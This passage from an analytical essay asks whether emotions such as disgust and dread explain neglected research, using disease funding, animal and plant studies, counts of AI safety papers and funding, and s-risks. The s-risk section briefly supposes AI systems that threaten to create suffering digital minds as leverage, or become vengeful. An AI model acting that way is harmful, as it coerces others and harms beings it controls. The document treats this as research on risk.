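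AIDS research may have done well because activists fought for it. Myers describes research by Deepak Hegde and Bhaven Sampat showing that when patient groups lobby Congress, politicians ask for research on their diseases, and those diseases often appear in the NIH's targeted grants. The lobbying tends to favour diseases that do a lot of harm and offer good scientific opportunities, so it doesn't simply pull money away from where it is needed.

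Shame could also affect research through lobbying, even if no scientist feels any. People with an embarrassing disease may not want to appear before Congress or put their name to a campaign. Their disease could then lose research funding to one whose patients are willing to speak in public. Interviews with scientists would be unlikely to reveal this, since the reluctant people would be the patients.

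Scientists seem to respond to need. Myers reports that Jay Bhattacharya and Mikko Packalen found that biomedical scientists as a whole pursue fields related to more common diseases, and fields where the opportunities for discovery are growing. But a common disease could still get less work than it deserves because it repels people.

None of these researchers measured disgust or stigma. Someone could do so by asking scientists and members of the public to rate how shameful or revolting each disease seems, then checking whether the ratings predict funding among diseases that do similar harm and are equally easy to study. They would also need to record how active the patient groups are. AIDS is stigmatized but has had very active patient groups, so without that record, stigma might appear to increase funding.

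### Attractive animals and plants

Zoologists have long complained that beautiful animals get more attention than ugly ones. Fleming and Bateman (2016), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, counted 14,248 publications since 1900 on 331 species of Australian land mammal. They called the native marsupials and egg-laying mammals "good", the introduced species "bad" and the native bats and rodents "ugly". Their figures give the following averages:

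| Group | Species | Publications | Publications per species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egg-laying mammals | 2 | 567 | 284 |
| Marsupials | 161 | 10,354 | 64 |
| Native bats | 83 | 622 | 7 |
| Native rodents | 65 | 965 | 15 |
| Introduced rodents | 3 | 381 | 127 |
| Other introduced mammals | 17 | 1,359 | 80 |

The native bats and rodents make up 45% of the species but have 11% of the publications. News reports concluded that scientists prefer cute animals. An ecologist disputed this in The Conversation's *The good, the bad and the ugly*, and the table suggests one reason for doubt. The introduced rodents belong to the same rat and mouse family as the native ones and are surely no cuter, yet they have more than eight times as many publications per species.

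Introduced animals get attention because they cause trouble. About a fifth of the research on them concerns methods, especially poison baits and other means of control. Most of Australia's federal conservation budget goes towards fighting invasive species, according to Scientific American's *Ugly Critters Get No Love*. Because the money is meant to solve a practical problem, scientists who want it have to study animals that many people want dead.

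Researchers also have a good scientific reason to favour the platypus and echidnas, which are the only mammals that lay eggs. Most of the research on them (69%) concerns their bodies and behaviour rather than their place in the wild. Marsupials are unusual too, but bats and rodents live almost everywhere, so a biologist in Europe has little need to study Australian bats or rodents.

Fleming and Bateman also found that scientists cite research on larger and more widespread animals more often, perhaps because such animals are easier to find and watch. A species' official extinction risk made no difference to the overall result. Size doesn't explain everything, since ecological research differed between groups even among animals that weigh less than 35 grams.

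"Ugly" was Fleming and Bateman's own label, and they didn't ask anyone to rate the animals' looks. A better test would compare species within the same group. If biologists prefer attractive animals, they should publish more about a pretty bat than about an ugly bat of the same size that lives in the same area and does the same amount of good or harm.

Research on wild plants comes closer to such a test, because a flower's colour and size are easy to record. Among 113 species in the south-western Alps, those with blue or white flowers have more publications than those with green or brown ones, and those with taller stems also have more. The plants' appearance accounts for about 15% of the differences in research attention, while their ecology and rarity account for almost none. These species share a small area, and mostly local botanists study them, so differences in climate or culture are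 less likely to explain the pattern.

But a plant's appearance affects how easy it is to study, as well as how botanists feel about it. A bright flower on a tall stem is easier to spot from a path, and botanists can measure it without kneeling. Plants with larger flowers have slightly fewer publications, which doesn't fit a simple preference for showy ones. The recorded traits explain only about a quarter of the differences in attention, and closely related plants often get similar amounts.

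If botanists choose flowers for their beauty, that would be evidence of attraction rather than disgust. The effect on numbers can be the same, because adding 5 points to a beautiful plant's appeal draws as many people away from a dull plant as subtracting 5 points from the dull plant's appeal. But the remedies would differ. A botanist who merely likes gentians might study a brown sedge for a slightly larger grant, while a researcher who can't bear to read about child abuse might refuse a grant of any size.

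## Which AI risks get papers and money

Looking for similar patterns in AI research requires knowing which risks people study and who funds the work. Several teams have counted papers, and some funders publish their totals. These figures don't measure feelings, but they can still be evidence against an emotional explanation that predicts little work on a subject that gets plenty.

### Counting conference papers

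The largest count, in *Whose Safety?* by Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro, covers 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. Seven are general conferences on AI, machine learning and language processing, and three specialise in ethics and society.

Silva and Oduro used language models to sort the papers by title and abstract. The first model classified each paper as AI safety, AI ethics, the reliability of narrower systems, or anything else. They told it to choose safety or ethics when in doubt, because a second model would check those papers. The second model dropped papers that covered safety or ethics only as a side issue, and gave each of the others one main topic. It kept 2,182 papers on safety and 4,226 on ethics.

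| Main topic | What the research tries to do | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Work out what happens inside a model | 761 |
| Red-teaming | Make a model misbehave in order to find its faults | 422 |
| Alignment training | Train a model to behave as people intend | 398 |
| Scheming and deception | Find out whether a model secretly works against its developers | 14 |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Measure whether a model could help cause mass harm | 11 |
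| Control | Keep a model from doing harm even if it tries to | 2 |
| Biorisk | Reduce the risk of AI-assisted biological attacks | 1 |
| AI welfare | Ask whether AI systems could be harmed | 1 |
| All other topics | | 572 |

The first three topics make up 72% of the safety papers. Scheming, dangerous-capability tests, control and biorisk together account for 28 papers, or 1.3%. Silva and Oduro conclude that the catastrophic risks behind the field's public case are almost absent from its published research.

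I think that goes too far. Their own definition of safety includes work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against loss of control and catastrophe. Someone who studies a model's internals to catch it lying is working on loss of control, but the paper counts as interpretability. Interpretability, alignment training and "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI on tasks that people can't easily check) add up to 1,272 papers. So loss of control is either the field's main subject or barely studied, depending on whether we include these papers.

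The same goes for biorisk, though probably to a lesser extent. A paper on tricking a chatbot into giving instructions for a biological weapon would probably count as red-teaming, because each paper is counted under only one main topic. Even if the true number of biorisk papers were 20 times the number counted, it would still be far below the 761 on interpretability.

### What the conference counts miss

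*Whose Safety?* leaves out preprints, journals, workshops, company reports, and the separate sections that some conferences have for datasets and benchmarks. Leaving out benchmarks probably affects dangerous-capability tests more than most topics, because many of these tests are standard sets of questions or tasks. Every public count also misses results that are kept secret.

AI companies were writing about biological weapons while the main conferences published almost nothing on them. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the technical documents for seven families of AI models, including GPT, Claude and DeepSeek, from 2022 to 2025. They found that cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons got more attention in 2024 and 2025. They counted any discussion of a threat, so a document could be included without reporting much research.

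Peer-reviewed papers can be a misleading guide to the field. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 of them, published up to November 2023. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning systems that fail when their data are corrupted or unusual. Someone who read only those papers would have thought this was the main worry in AI safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh warn that much of the work first appears as preprints, and that web forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum are central to some parts of the field.

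The definition of safety also makes a large difference. Silva and Oduro compared their results with an earlier classification of many of the same papers by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller. The two classifications agreed on 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had called ethics, but on only 27% of those they had called safety. Silva and Oduro put most of the other safety papers under reliability or general machine learning. When a second language model repeated part of their sorting, it agreed on the broad group of topics for 85% of the papers, so the choice of definition seems to matter more than the model's mistakes.

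The largest count of papers has no category for child sexual abuse, suicide or addiction among its safety or ethics topics. A paper on one of these would count under another heading, such as red-teaming. The count therefore can't show whether disgust affects how much research is done on child sexual abuse, the most repugnant subject in AI safety.

### Deskilling, addiction and other everyday harms

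Chalkidis and Søgaard also searched the titles and abstracts of papers at the leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. These conferences published about 18,000 papers in 2025, and more than 2,000 concerned AI safety. Only ten dealt with AI's effects on users' thinking or mental health. Two of the ten were about addiction, and none was about deskilling, the gradual loss of skills that people stop practising because AI does the work.

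The most common subjects were false information and discrimination. Malicious use came well behind, followed by harmful content. Chalkidis and Søgaard call their results approximate because a keyword search misses papers that use other words. For example, a study of students who no longer check their own arithmetic might not contain the word "deskilling".

More research on these harms appears outside AI conferences. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe a study in a medical journal which found that doctors became worse at colonoscopies after working with AI assistance. The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users for four weeks and found that those who spent more time with the chatbot tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. Doctors and psychologists may be better placed than computer scientists to study such harms, which would partly explain the shortage of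 conference papers.

But the people who can change the chatbots, AI developers and computer scientists, don't seem to write much about these harms. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) analysed 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. Only 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers matched a search for words related to risky uses of AI, such as medicine and finance, or to problems such as misinformation, persuasion and copyright.

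Six company papers and 16 university papers were about what Strauss and colleagues call behavioural risks, and none covered addiction. The search terms included "reward-hacking", in which a model exploits flaws in the way its trainers score it. That is usually a problem with the model's behaviour rather than the user's, so the totals may be too high.

For other subjects, the search by Strauss and colleagues was probably too narrow. They found only five papers on copyright, while *Whose Safety?*, which covers far more papers, has 190 on copyright, consent and the origins of content. Still, the gaps they report include finance, hiring and advertising, which few people find horrifying. Researchers at these institutions seem to pay little attention to how people use AI in practice, whether the subject is upsetting or dull.

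### Setting the papers beside expert ratings

To tell whether attention is proportionate, we need an estimate of how serious each risk is. Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it could cause in the next five years. The levels ran from negligible harm to catastrophe, which meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

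If nobody takes new precautions, dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks have the highest average severity scores, at 3.49 out of 5 each. Concentration of power averaged 3.47 and false information 3.44. These differences are too small to justify much difference in funding. The estimated chances of catastrophe vary more, but they are also uncertain. For weapons and cyberattacks, for example, the 95% confidence interval runs from 15.1% to 27.5%.

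The table below sets some of these ratings beside the nearest counts from *Whose Safety?*.

| Topic in the conference count | Papers, 2020–2025 | Nearest risk in the expert survey | Experts' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming, control and dangerous-capability tests | 27 | Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% chance of catastrophe |
| Biorisk | 1 | Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% chance of catastrophe |
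| No matching topic | – | Concentration of power | 18.0% chance of catastrophe |
| Misinformation and public discourse | 187 | False information | 12.8% chance of catastrophe |
| No matching topic | – | Overreliance and unsafe use | 20th of 24 by severity |

The paper counts can't be divided by the ratings to measure neglect, because the two use different categories. Silva and Oduro sorted safety papers mainly by method, while Saeri and colleagues sorted risks by the harm they cause. Interpretability could help with dangerous capabilities, false information and several other risks, so its 761 papers can't be matched to a single rating. The survey also groups biological weapons with malware and autonomous weapons, and its 21% applies to the whole category.

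Some of the subjects most relevant to questions about emotion are even harder to pick out in the survey. Its "toxic content" category covers both child sexual abuse material and swearing. Humiliating sexual images of adults seem to belong under fraud and scams. Deskilling falls between two categories, since emotional dependence on AI counts as overreliance, while people becoming "cognitively enfeebled" counts as a loss of human agency. The experts therefore never rated deskilling or abuse images separately.

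The harm scale may also have lowered the rating for overreliance. It had ten areas of harm, such as physical injury, financial loss and damage to privacy, but none for mental health or lost skills. An expert who worried about addiction could count the suicides it might cause, but had no obvious place to record millions of people becoming lonelier or less able to think for themselves. A similar problem led Saeri and colleagues to leave AI welfare out of their charts. So we can't conclude that deskilling gets little research because it isn't serious.

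### Where the money goes

Funding figures need just as much care, because funders' totals count money at different stages. An adviser may recommend a grant that the donor never makes. A foundation may commit money this year but pay it out over the next three. It may also forecast its future commitments, and forecasts can be badly wrong.

Coefficient Giving, the biggest donor, mostly publishes commitments. The totals in the first two rows below come from its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The third row covers the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which advises the investor Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The SFF figures come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which Manifund, a small grantmaking platform, updated on 1 November.

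| Funder and cause | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | $168 million committed | $351 million committed | Over $1 billion forecast |
| Coefficient Giving, biosecurity | $30 million in grants | $65 million in grants | More than $150 million by September |
| SFF, all causes | $41 million in total | $34.3 million recommended | $63.1 million recommended in the main round |

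Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. But much of the new money is spread over several years. Redwood Research is due to get more than $70 million over two years, and the research group Epoch AI $68 million over three. The biosecurity figures cover work on biological risks in general, so we can't tell how much of that money is for work on AI.

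Totals differ between sources even for a single donor and year. Manifund lists $409 million for Coefficient Giving in 2025, while the foundation's own figure is $351 million. Manifund added together two of the foundation's public funds, one for AI ($324 million) and one for global catastrophic risks more broadly ($85 million). The public lists also omit some grants, including the foundation's largest AI safety grant so far, the $160 million it approved in 2026 for Resolution, a new organisation working on alignment.

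Funding forecasts can be far off. SFF expected to recommend $14–28 million in its main 2026 round, but recommended $63.1 million. The round's "Freedom Track" was estimated at $2–4 million and ended up with $31.2 million.

In SFF's 2025 round, about $29.4 million went to organisations working on AI and $2.6 million to biosecurity, based on how recipients describe their work on their websites. The remaining $2.3 million or so went to other causes, including longevity and forecasting. This split is rough because some organisations work on several causes and a grant may pay for only one of them.

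Manifund lists expected 2026 giving for 13 funders, which adds up to about $1.85 billion, more than half of it from Coefficient Giving. The true total is somewhat lower because some of the funders give to one another. Some of the entries are uncertain. The $200 million for Longview Philanthropy comes from a target on a web page that Longview has since taken down. The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is Manifund's own estimate, and by November the foundation hadn't published a list of its AI safety grants. It had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programmes, including medical research, but had paid out just under $200 million.

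Nearly all of these funders are charities or private donors. The total excludes most government budgets and what AI companies spend on their own safety research.

None of the totals breaks down AI safety funding by threat model, but a few funders name the harms they care about. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, plans to give up to $100 million in 2026, with AI welfare as one of several areas. The OpenAI Foundation's priorities include AI's effects on young people. Global Technology Risk, a German foundation, has committed €50 million over three to seven years to subjects including AI's gradual effects on human development and social behaviour. This programme could fund work on deskilling, but the foundation hasn't said how much each subject will receive.

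### Does emotion fit the pattern?

Biological attacks are a good test of how dread affects funding and research, because an engineered pandemic has almost all the features that make up the dread factor. If dread makes people avoid a subject, biorisk should have little money and few papers, and if dread attracts them, it should have plenty of both. Instead, Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants grew at least fivefold in two years, while the conferences published only one paper on the subject.

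The funding and paper totals don't show whether dread makes donors give and researchers stay away. It might, since a donor can pay for pandemic research without having to think about pandemics all day. But the paper count may also be low because biosecurity researchers publish in biology journals, report privately to governments or hold back results that could help an attacker.

Coefficient Giving's biosecurity funding also seems to have grown along with its whole budget, which makes the growth look less remarkable. For each dollar it committed to AI safety, the foundation gave about 18 cents to biosecurity in 2024 and 19 cents in 2025. The foundation says it sped up its AI funding because powerful AI may arrive sooner than it had thought, and because it expects new donors to enter the field. The change in forecast explains the timing, though its staff may well be frightened too.

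Control is another subject that looks neglected only if we count papers. *Whose Safety?* has two papers on it, but Redwood Research, which helped pioneer it, is getting tens of millions of dollars. If horror at the thought of hostile AI kept people away from control, Redwood would presumably have trouble spending the money. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, but it is describing AI safety and biosecurity in general.

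Red-teaming upsets some of the people who do it, yet it has more papers than any other safety topic except interpretability. This does not fit easily with the idea that researchers avoid distressing work, but the researchers who write these papers may not read much of the disturbing output. About 94% of all safety papers rely on automated measurements, and only 1% include studies of people.

Silva and Oduro also recorded how often safety papers mention harm to people or social groups. At first sight, their results support avoidance:

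| Main topic | Papers | Share that mention harm to people |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 2% |
| Red-teaming | 422 | 22% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 17% |
| Adversarial robustness | 127 | 7% |
| Safeguards | 124 | 8% |
| Scalable oversight | 113 | 5% |
| Harm and trustworthiness tests | 91 | 26% |
| Auditing by outsiders | 13 | 46% |

Researchers say the least about victims in the topic with the most papers, and the most in the topic with the fewest, but the topics in between don't follow this pattern. Papers on scalable oversight, safeguards and adversarial robustness (making models resist attacks) rarely mention victims, yet each topic has less than a third as many papers as red-teaming. Computer scientists in general don't seem to mind writing about people who get hurt, since 78% of AI ethics papers mention harm to people and there are almost twice as many ethics papers as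 safety papers.

A risk can get a lot of attention without causing much dread. Discrimination doesn't resemble a nuclear accident, but it has 1,778 papers in *Whose Safety?*, more than twice as many as interpretability. Anger may help explain this, but so may the fact that researchers can measure discrimination with a spreadsheet. So a lack of dread may not be why researchers neglect deskilling, even though forgetting how to write an essay isn't fatal or sudden and most people can choose to practise.

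Privacy and surveillance make a more useful comparison, since they concern much the same fear. In the German survey by Brauner and colleagues, the public thought AI that supervises people's private lives was far riskier than AI that destroys humanity. The conferences published 949 papers on privacy but only 27 on surveillance and policing. Public fear of surveillance can't explain this 35-fold difference, but the kind of work each subject involves might. A computer scientist can prove mathematically that a method leaks very little personal data, but would need access to a police force to find out how officers use a face-recognition system.

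It is almost impossible to tell from these figures whether disgust affects which risks researchers study. Chalkidis and Søgaard group child sexual abuse material with cyberattacks and weapons under malicious use, so the category could grow because of papers about hacking even if none were about abuse. Someone would have to go through the abstracts and count the abuse papers separately.

### Five causes that involve no emotion

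The five reasons that Chalkidis and Søgaard give for the neglect of deskilling and addiction overlap, and none of them fits every risk.

**Regulation.** Companies deal first with harms that could get them fined or shut down, such as discrimination and illegal content. This fits companies' technical documents better than it fits published research. Strauss and colleagues found that companies' attention to bias has declined and that universities now do most of the research on it. Discrimination is still illegal, but companies can obey the law without publishing anything.

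China may soon provide a test of whether regulation drives research. According to Chalkidis and Søgaard, it is the only country whose AI rules directly address addiction, for example by limiting how long people can use a chatbot. If regulation does drive research, Chinese companies should start to publish more on addiction than American ones do.

Companies want customers to trust their products and feel comfortable using them, so they have good reason to reduce false answers and offensive language. They have much less reason to persuade people to use a chatbot less. Commercial interest is probably the most convincing explanation for why companies neglect addiction, but universities neglect it too. By Strauss and colleagues' figures, behavioural risks account for about 0.4% of papers on generative AI at both the companies and the universities. If profit were the main obstacle, we would expect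 the universities' share to be much higher.

**Tangibility** may explain why some risks get more attention, since some harms, such as violent images, are easier to recognise than others. The contrast between privacy and surveillance fits this explanation well. False information doesn't, as Chalkidis and Søgaard partly concede. It is one of the two most common subjects in their count, even though they say it can be hard to identify because people dispute the facts and checking them takes effort.

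**Easy progress.** Academics need to publish often, so they prefer problems that yield results quickly. A red-teamer can run thousands of automated attacks in an afternoon, whereas a study of deskilling has to follow people for months. "Agent foundations", the most theoretical part of AI safety, also fits this pattern. Its share of safety papers fell from 17.6% in 2020 (about six papers) to 0.6% in 2025 (about eight) because the rest of the field grew enormously, mostly in areas where results come faster.

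Interpretability is a partial exception. It is the most popular safety topic, even though the specialists surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues didn't consider it tractable on a $10 million budget. Researchers may find it easy to publish a small discovery about a model even when the larger problem is far from solved. Their careers depend on whether the next paper is easy, but funders may have different priorities.

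**Industry's influence on universities.** Companies have the money, the computers and many of the best researchers, so academics tend to follow their lead. This would explain why universities and companies give behavioural risks equally little attention, and why papers on red-teaming and alignment training multiplied after companies released chatbots. But academics don't always follow, since they kept working on bias after companies lost interest. Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly few papers written jointly by the two groups, so any influence probably comes more from which models and data are available than from direct collaboration.

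The five causes explain the missing papers on deskilling and addiction, which Chalkidis and Søgaard had in mind, better than those on biological weapons. Companies take biological weapons seriously, donors pay for the work, and the specialists in O'Brien and colleagues' survey thought progress was possible. The choice of publications and the need for secrecy better explain the missing papers on biological weapons.

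Other critics blame the field's values. Silva and Oduro, whose main subject is anti-Black racism, argue that whether AI researchers call a harm a catastrophe or a bias depends on who suffers it. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none is mainly about it. However, Silva and Oduro acknowledge that their definitions produce part of this split by classing most research on bias as ethics rather than safety.

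Strauss and colleagues blame commercial pressure and an "x-risk" ideology, a preoccupation with threats to human existence. They infer this from the history of the field and didn't ask researchers about their beliefs. If this ideology set the agenda at conferences, there would probably be more than 11 conference papers on dangerous-capability tests.

Their point about data is easier to check. AI companies hold the records of what people say to chatbots, and outside researchers rarely see them. An academic who wants to study addiction may have funding and face no commercial pressure, but still have no data to analyse. OpenAI was a partner in the four-week study of loneliness among ChatGPT users, which suggests that such work is possible when researchers have access. If companies opened their records to universities and papers on addiction still did not appear, a lack of data would no longer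 be a good explanation.

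## A hard case: risks of extreme suffering

S-risks are risks of suffering far greater than any that has occurred so far. Researchers who study addiction want companies' records of how people use chatbots, but there are no records of an s-risk coming true. Studying s-risks therefore requires imagining that suffering, which many people would rather not do. This makes s-risks the best candidate for a subject that AI researchers neglect out of aversion, although most of the unemotional explanations for neglect also apply to them.

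### How AI could cause suffering on a vast scale

Daniel (2017), in *S-risks*, argues that suffering "on a cosmic scale" could happen without anyone wanting it. Max Daniel worked for the Foundational Research Institute, which later became the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a London charity. He illustrates the argument with an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which a digital copy of a woman's mind refuses to run a smart home. The operator speeds up her experience of time, so she spends months in solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. He has nothing against her and wants only to make her obey.

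AI systems in conflict might threaten to cause suffering. Suppose two systems are competing for the same resources, and one of them cares whether digital minds suffer. The other threatens to create millions of suffering minds unless the first gives up the resources. If the first refuses, the other may carry out the threat so that its next one is more believable.

People could also cause an s-risk deliberately. A dictator who wants to torture his enemies needs guards, and some guards might refuse. AI systems that obeyed every order would remove that obstacle, and he could easily make more of them. DiGiovanni adds in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* that an AI system might itself become vengeful if its development favoured revenge, as human evolution seems to have done.

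Digital minds might also suffer without anybody noticing. Philosophers disagree about whether software can suffer. Daniel worries that, if it can, the first such minds could be "voiceless", or unable to tell anyone. A powerful AI might create huge numbers of them as workers and use suffering to guide their behaviour, much as pain teaches people not to touch a hot plate. DiGiovanni compares s-risks with factory farming. By 2020, the meat industry was killing about 70 billion land animals a year, mostly because people want meat and not because they want animals to suffer.

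### Why people might look away

The outcome of an s-risk would be worse than death for its victims, and most people can do nothing to prevent it. People are most likely to avoid bad news when they can't act on it, and no law or employer requires anyone to think about s-risks. The subject also lacks some barriers that complicate other cases, since studying it is legal and much of the work needs no secret data or expensive equipment.

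The philosopher Magnus Vinding has made the most detailed argument that people avoid thinking about extreme suffering. In *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020), he points out that thinking about extreme suffering is painful, so people have a selfish reason not to. They then judge it less important than they would if they had faced it. Wishful thinking makes this worse, since hardly anyone wants to believe that preventing suffering matters more than everything else.

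Vinding used to think that happiness and suffering were equally important. He says he rejected arguments for giving priority to suffering mainly because "I would shy away from the issue". To show how poorly people imagine extreme suffering, he tells a story about Jane, who is sick with worry about an exam. Her parents are killed, then sadists kidnap and torture her, and finally they torture her siblings too. Each stage makes the previous one seem mild. Readers who skip the story are also shying away from the issue.

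Vinding's argument is about moral judgement, though, not how researchers choose their subjects. His account of his own past is also open to doubt, because people who change their minds can come to see their old opinion as evasion. Pain can distort judgement in the other direction too. Vinding mentions a friend who became more sympathetic to his views after a heartbreak. He takes this as a sign of how little people usually think about suffering, but a critic could say that the heartbreak made suffering seem more important than it is.

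Tobias Baumann, who founded the Center for Reducing Suffering with Vinding, devotes a chapter of *Avoiding the Worst* (2022), which he calls the first book on s-risks, to cognitive biases. In an interview summarised in Sentientism's *S-Risks with Tobias Baumann*, he named wishful thinking, confirmation bias and scope neglect, a form of numbness to very large numbers. Scope neglect involves too little feeling rather than too much. This matters for recruiting researchers, because vivid stories like Jane's might help people who feel nothing but could drive away people who already feel too much.

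The daily work of research on s-risks is less gruesome than the subject. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes testing whether AI models become spiteful after training on zero-sum games. A researcher could do this for months without picturing anyone in pain. So if aversion keeps people away from s-risks, it probably does so before they start, whereas red-teamers are often distressed by the work itself.

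### One person who stays away

The clearest testimony comes from a LessWrong discussion, *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?*, which began after GPT-4 came out in 2023. The post asks why so few people in AI safety and effective altruism (a movement that looks for the most effective ways to help others) prioritize s-risks. One commenter describes having deep psychological trauma related to pain, finds it frightening to think about s-risks for long, and might not be able to do so clearly. "The fear is what keeps me away," the commenter writes, and calls this a flaw.

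The comment is direct evidence that fear can make someone avoid the subject. The commenter knows what s-risks are, doesn't dismiss them as unlikely, and gives fear as the reason for staying away. But the comment doesn't show that the field lost a researcher, because the commenter may never have intended to become one. The fear also had an unusual cause, and someone without that trauma might find the subject unpleasant but manageable.

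The commenter guesses that a few alignment researchers may avoid s-risks for similar reasons, since LessWrong seems to attract people with psychological scars. We can't estimate how many from one comment. People who find the subject unbearable probably wouldn't open a post with "AI hell" in its title, so the discussion may have missed most of them. On the other hand, asking people why they neglect something invites them to offer a psychological reason.

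Even a rare fear could matter in a field as small as s-risk research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of 1,000 alignment researchers have a fear like this, and that a tenth of those 50 would otherwise have worked on s-risks. Losing those five people would barely affect alignment research, but they might be a substantial addition to s-risk research.

### Reasons that involve no fear

Another commenter in the same discussion thought the neglect of s-risks needed no special explanation, because people are complacent about anything that doesn't directly affect them and their families, including nuclear war and financial crises. That is probably true of the public, but it doesn't explain why people who already work on remote dangers from AI would study extinction rather than s-risks.

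Low probability might be a reason for researchers to study s-risks less. DiGiovanni concedes that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction, but Daniel thought s-risks in general were not much less likely than extinction caused by AI. *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* suggests a chance of 0.1–10% between now and shortly after superintelligence arrives. According to Rozas's *Review of the book*, Baumann puts the chance at no less than 0.1%.

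If extinction has a 10% chance and an s-risk has a 0.1% chance, and both are equally easy to reduce, the s-risk would have to be 100 times as bad to deserve equal weight. Some people think it is at least that bad. But Rozas points out that if an outcome is bad enough, this reasoning makes it the top priority however small its probability, which most people find hard to accept. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-negligible* replies that taking s-risks seriously doesn't mean putting them above every other moral concern.

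The estimates may not refer to the same thing. Rozas objects that Baumann's definition depends on total suffering. Under this definition, a future in which a vast population across the universe had wonderful lives, apart from a few minutes of mild discomfort each, would count as a serious s-risk. A researcher could think such a future quite likely and a hellish one almost impossible, and not consider either worth spending a career on.

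**Doubts about tractability** could deter even someone who finds s-risks likely and horrifying, because it is very hard to predict how actions today will affect the distant future. DiGiovanni responds that researchers can try to influence nearer events with lasting effects, such as the choice of goals for the first AI system powerful enough to prevent anyone from changing them.

The LessWrong post is more optimistic and argues that s-risks are easier to prevent than misalignment. It compares a solution to escrow, in which a neutral party holds the payment until both sides have kept their promises, so that people who don't trust each other can still trade. AI systems with completely different goals might all adopt something similar, because they would all lose from a war, but nobody has built it yet. When Sentientism asked Baumann what people can do about s-risks, he said the answer was perhaps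 more research and acknowledged that this might feel unsatisfactory.

People who agree on all the facts can still have different priorities because their values differ. The LessWrong post's author would accept one second of extreme suffering only in return for about ten years of extreme bliss, a ratio of roughly 1 to 300 million, though the ratio varies widely between scenarios. A commenter on the post cares mainly about how much positive experience there is, and considers s-risks only when they would be widespread enough to amount to existential risks.

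If Vinding is right, some people hold such values partly because they have avoided looking at suffering, so we can't treat values as entirely separate from aversion. Values also explain low priority better than complete neglect. As *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* argues, people with very different values still want to stay well away from the worst futures.

The field's origins may also put people off. Daniel's institute was committed to suffering-focused ethics, which gives special priority to reducing suffering, so a newcomer could easily conclude that s-risk research is only for people who share that commitment. Daniel also worried that funders would find cosmic suffering and artificial minds "just too weird", and jokes about Roko's basilisk probably made this problem worse. He took some comfort from the history of AI safety, which people had widely ridiculed ten years earlier.

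**The belief that alignment covers s-risks** is partly correct. Daniel says some existing safety work reduces both extinction risk and s-risks. But DiGiovanni argues that solving alignment is neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent s-risks from AI. It isn't sufficient because, for example, an AI that does exactly what its owner wants could have a cruel owner. It may not be necessary because, in Daniel's example, a superintelligent AI that was certain to shut down after 1,000 years could still kill everyone but couldn't cause suffering that lasted longer than that.

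This belief could have a large effect even if fear plays no part. A researcher who holds it can care deeply about s-risks but spend a career on alignment, and so never be counted as an s-risk researcher.

### How many people and how much money

The LessWrong post estimated that about a tenth as many people worked on s-risks as on alignment. It counted mainly CLR and, to some extent, the Center for Reducing Suffering. The proportion is probably lower now because alignment has grown so much.

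The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) lost its executive director in January 2025 and its new research director in August. It hoped to raise $400,000 to complete its 2026 budget and hire three to five people, an expansion that suggests CLR is not large. Perhaps 15 to 40 people in the world work mainly on s-risks, including independent researchers. At $100,000 to $150,000 each, employing them would cost between $1.5 million and $6 million a year. The headcount and total cost are guesses, but even $6 million is only about 0.3% of the $1.85 billion that Manifund's list of AI safety funders adds up to for 2026.

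Macroscopic could make the share look much larger. It gave about $30 million in 2025 and may give up to $100 million in 2026, or more than 5% of the same total. According to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* (2026), it aims to reduce existential risks from conflict, prevent catastrophic misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical people, and improve AI welfare. These match the three main causes of s-risks closely, but people have other reasons to fund all of them:

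| What Macroscopic funds | How it could reduce s-risks | Another reason to fund it |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation between AI systems | Prevents wars and threats between them | AI agents with different owners are starting to deal with one another |
| Preventing misuse | Keeps powerful AI away from cruel people | The same safeguards could stop cyberattacks and biological attacks |
| AI welfare | Discourages people from mistreating digital minds | AI systems might matter morally even in small numbers |

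Macroscopic's grants show the same overlap. It has supported CLR, but also the Institute for Law and AI, which does legal research on AI in general. Manifund reports that Macroscopic also funds animal welfare and "reason & democracy", and makes for-profit investments. The $100 million is a maximum, and Manifund doesn't break it down by subject, so work specifically on s-risks could receive a small fraction of it.

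Adding up budgets would also count some money twice. Macroscopic has funded the Cooperative AI Foundation, which helped pay for CLR's research on spite. The foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* justifies its spending by the opportunities and risks that arise when AI agents from different owners interact, so a scientist could apply without having heard of s-risks.

Other funders seem to give little money to the subject. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave CLR $200,000 in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)*. That was about 0.6% of the funding it recommended that year.

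### Does the growth count against aversion?

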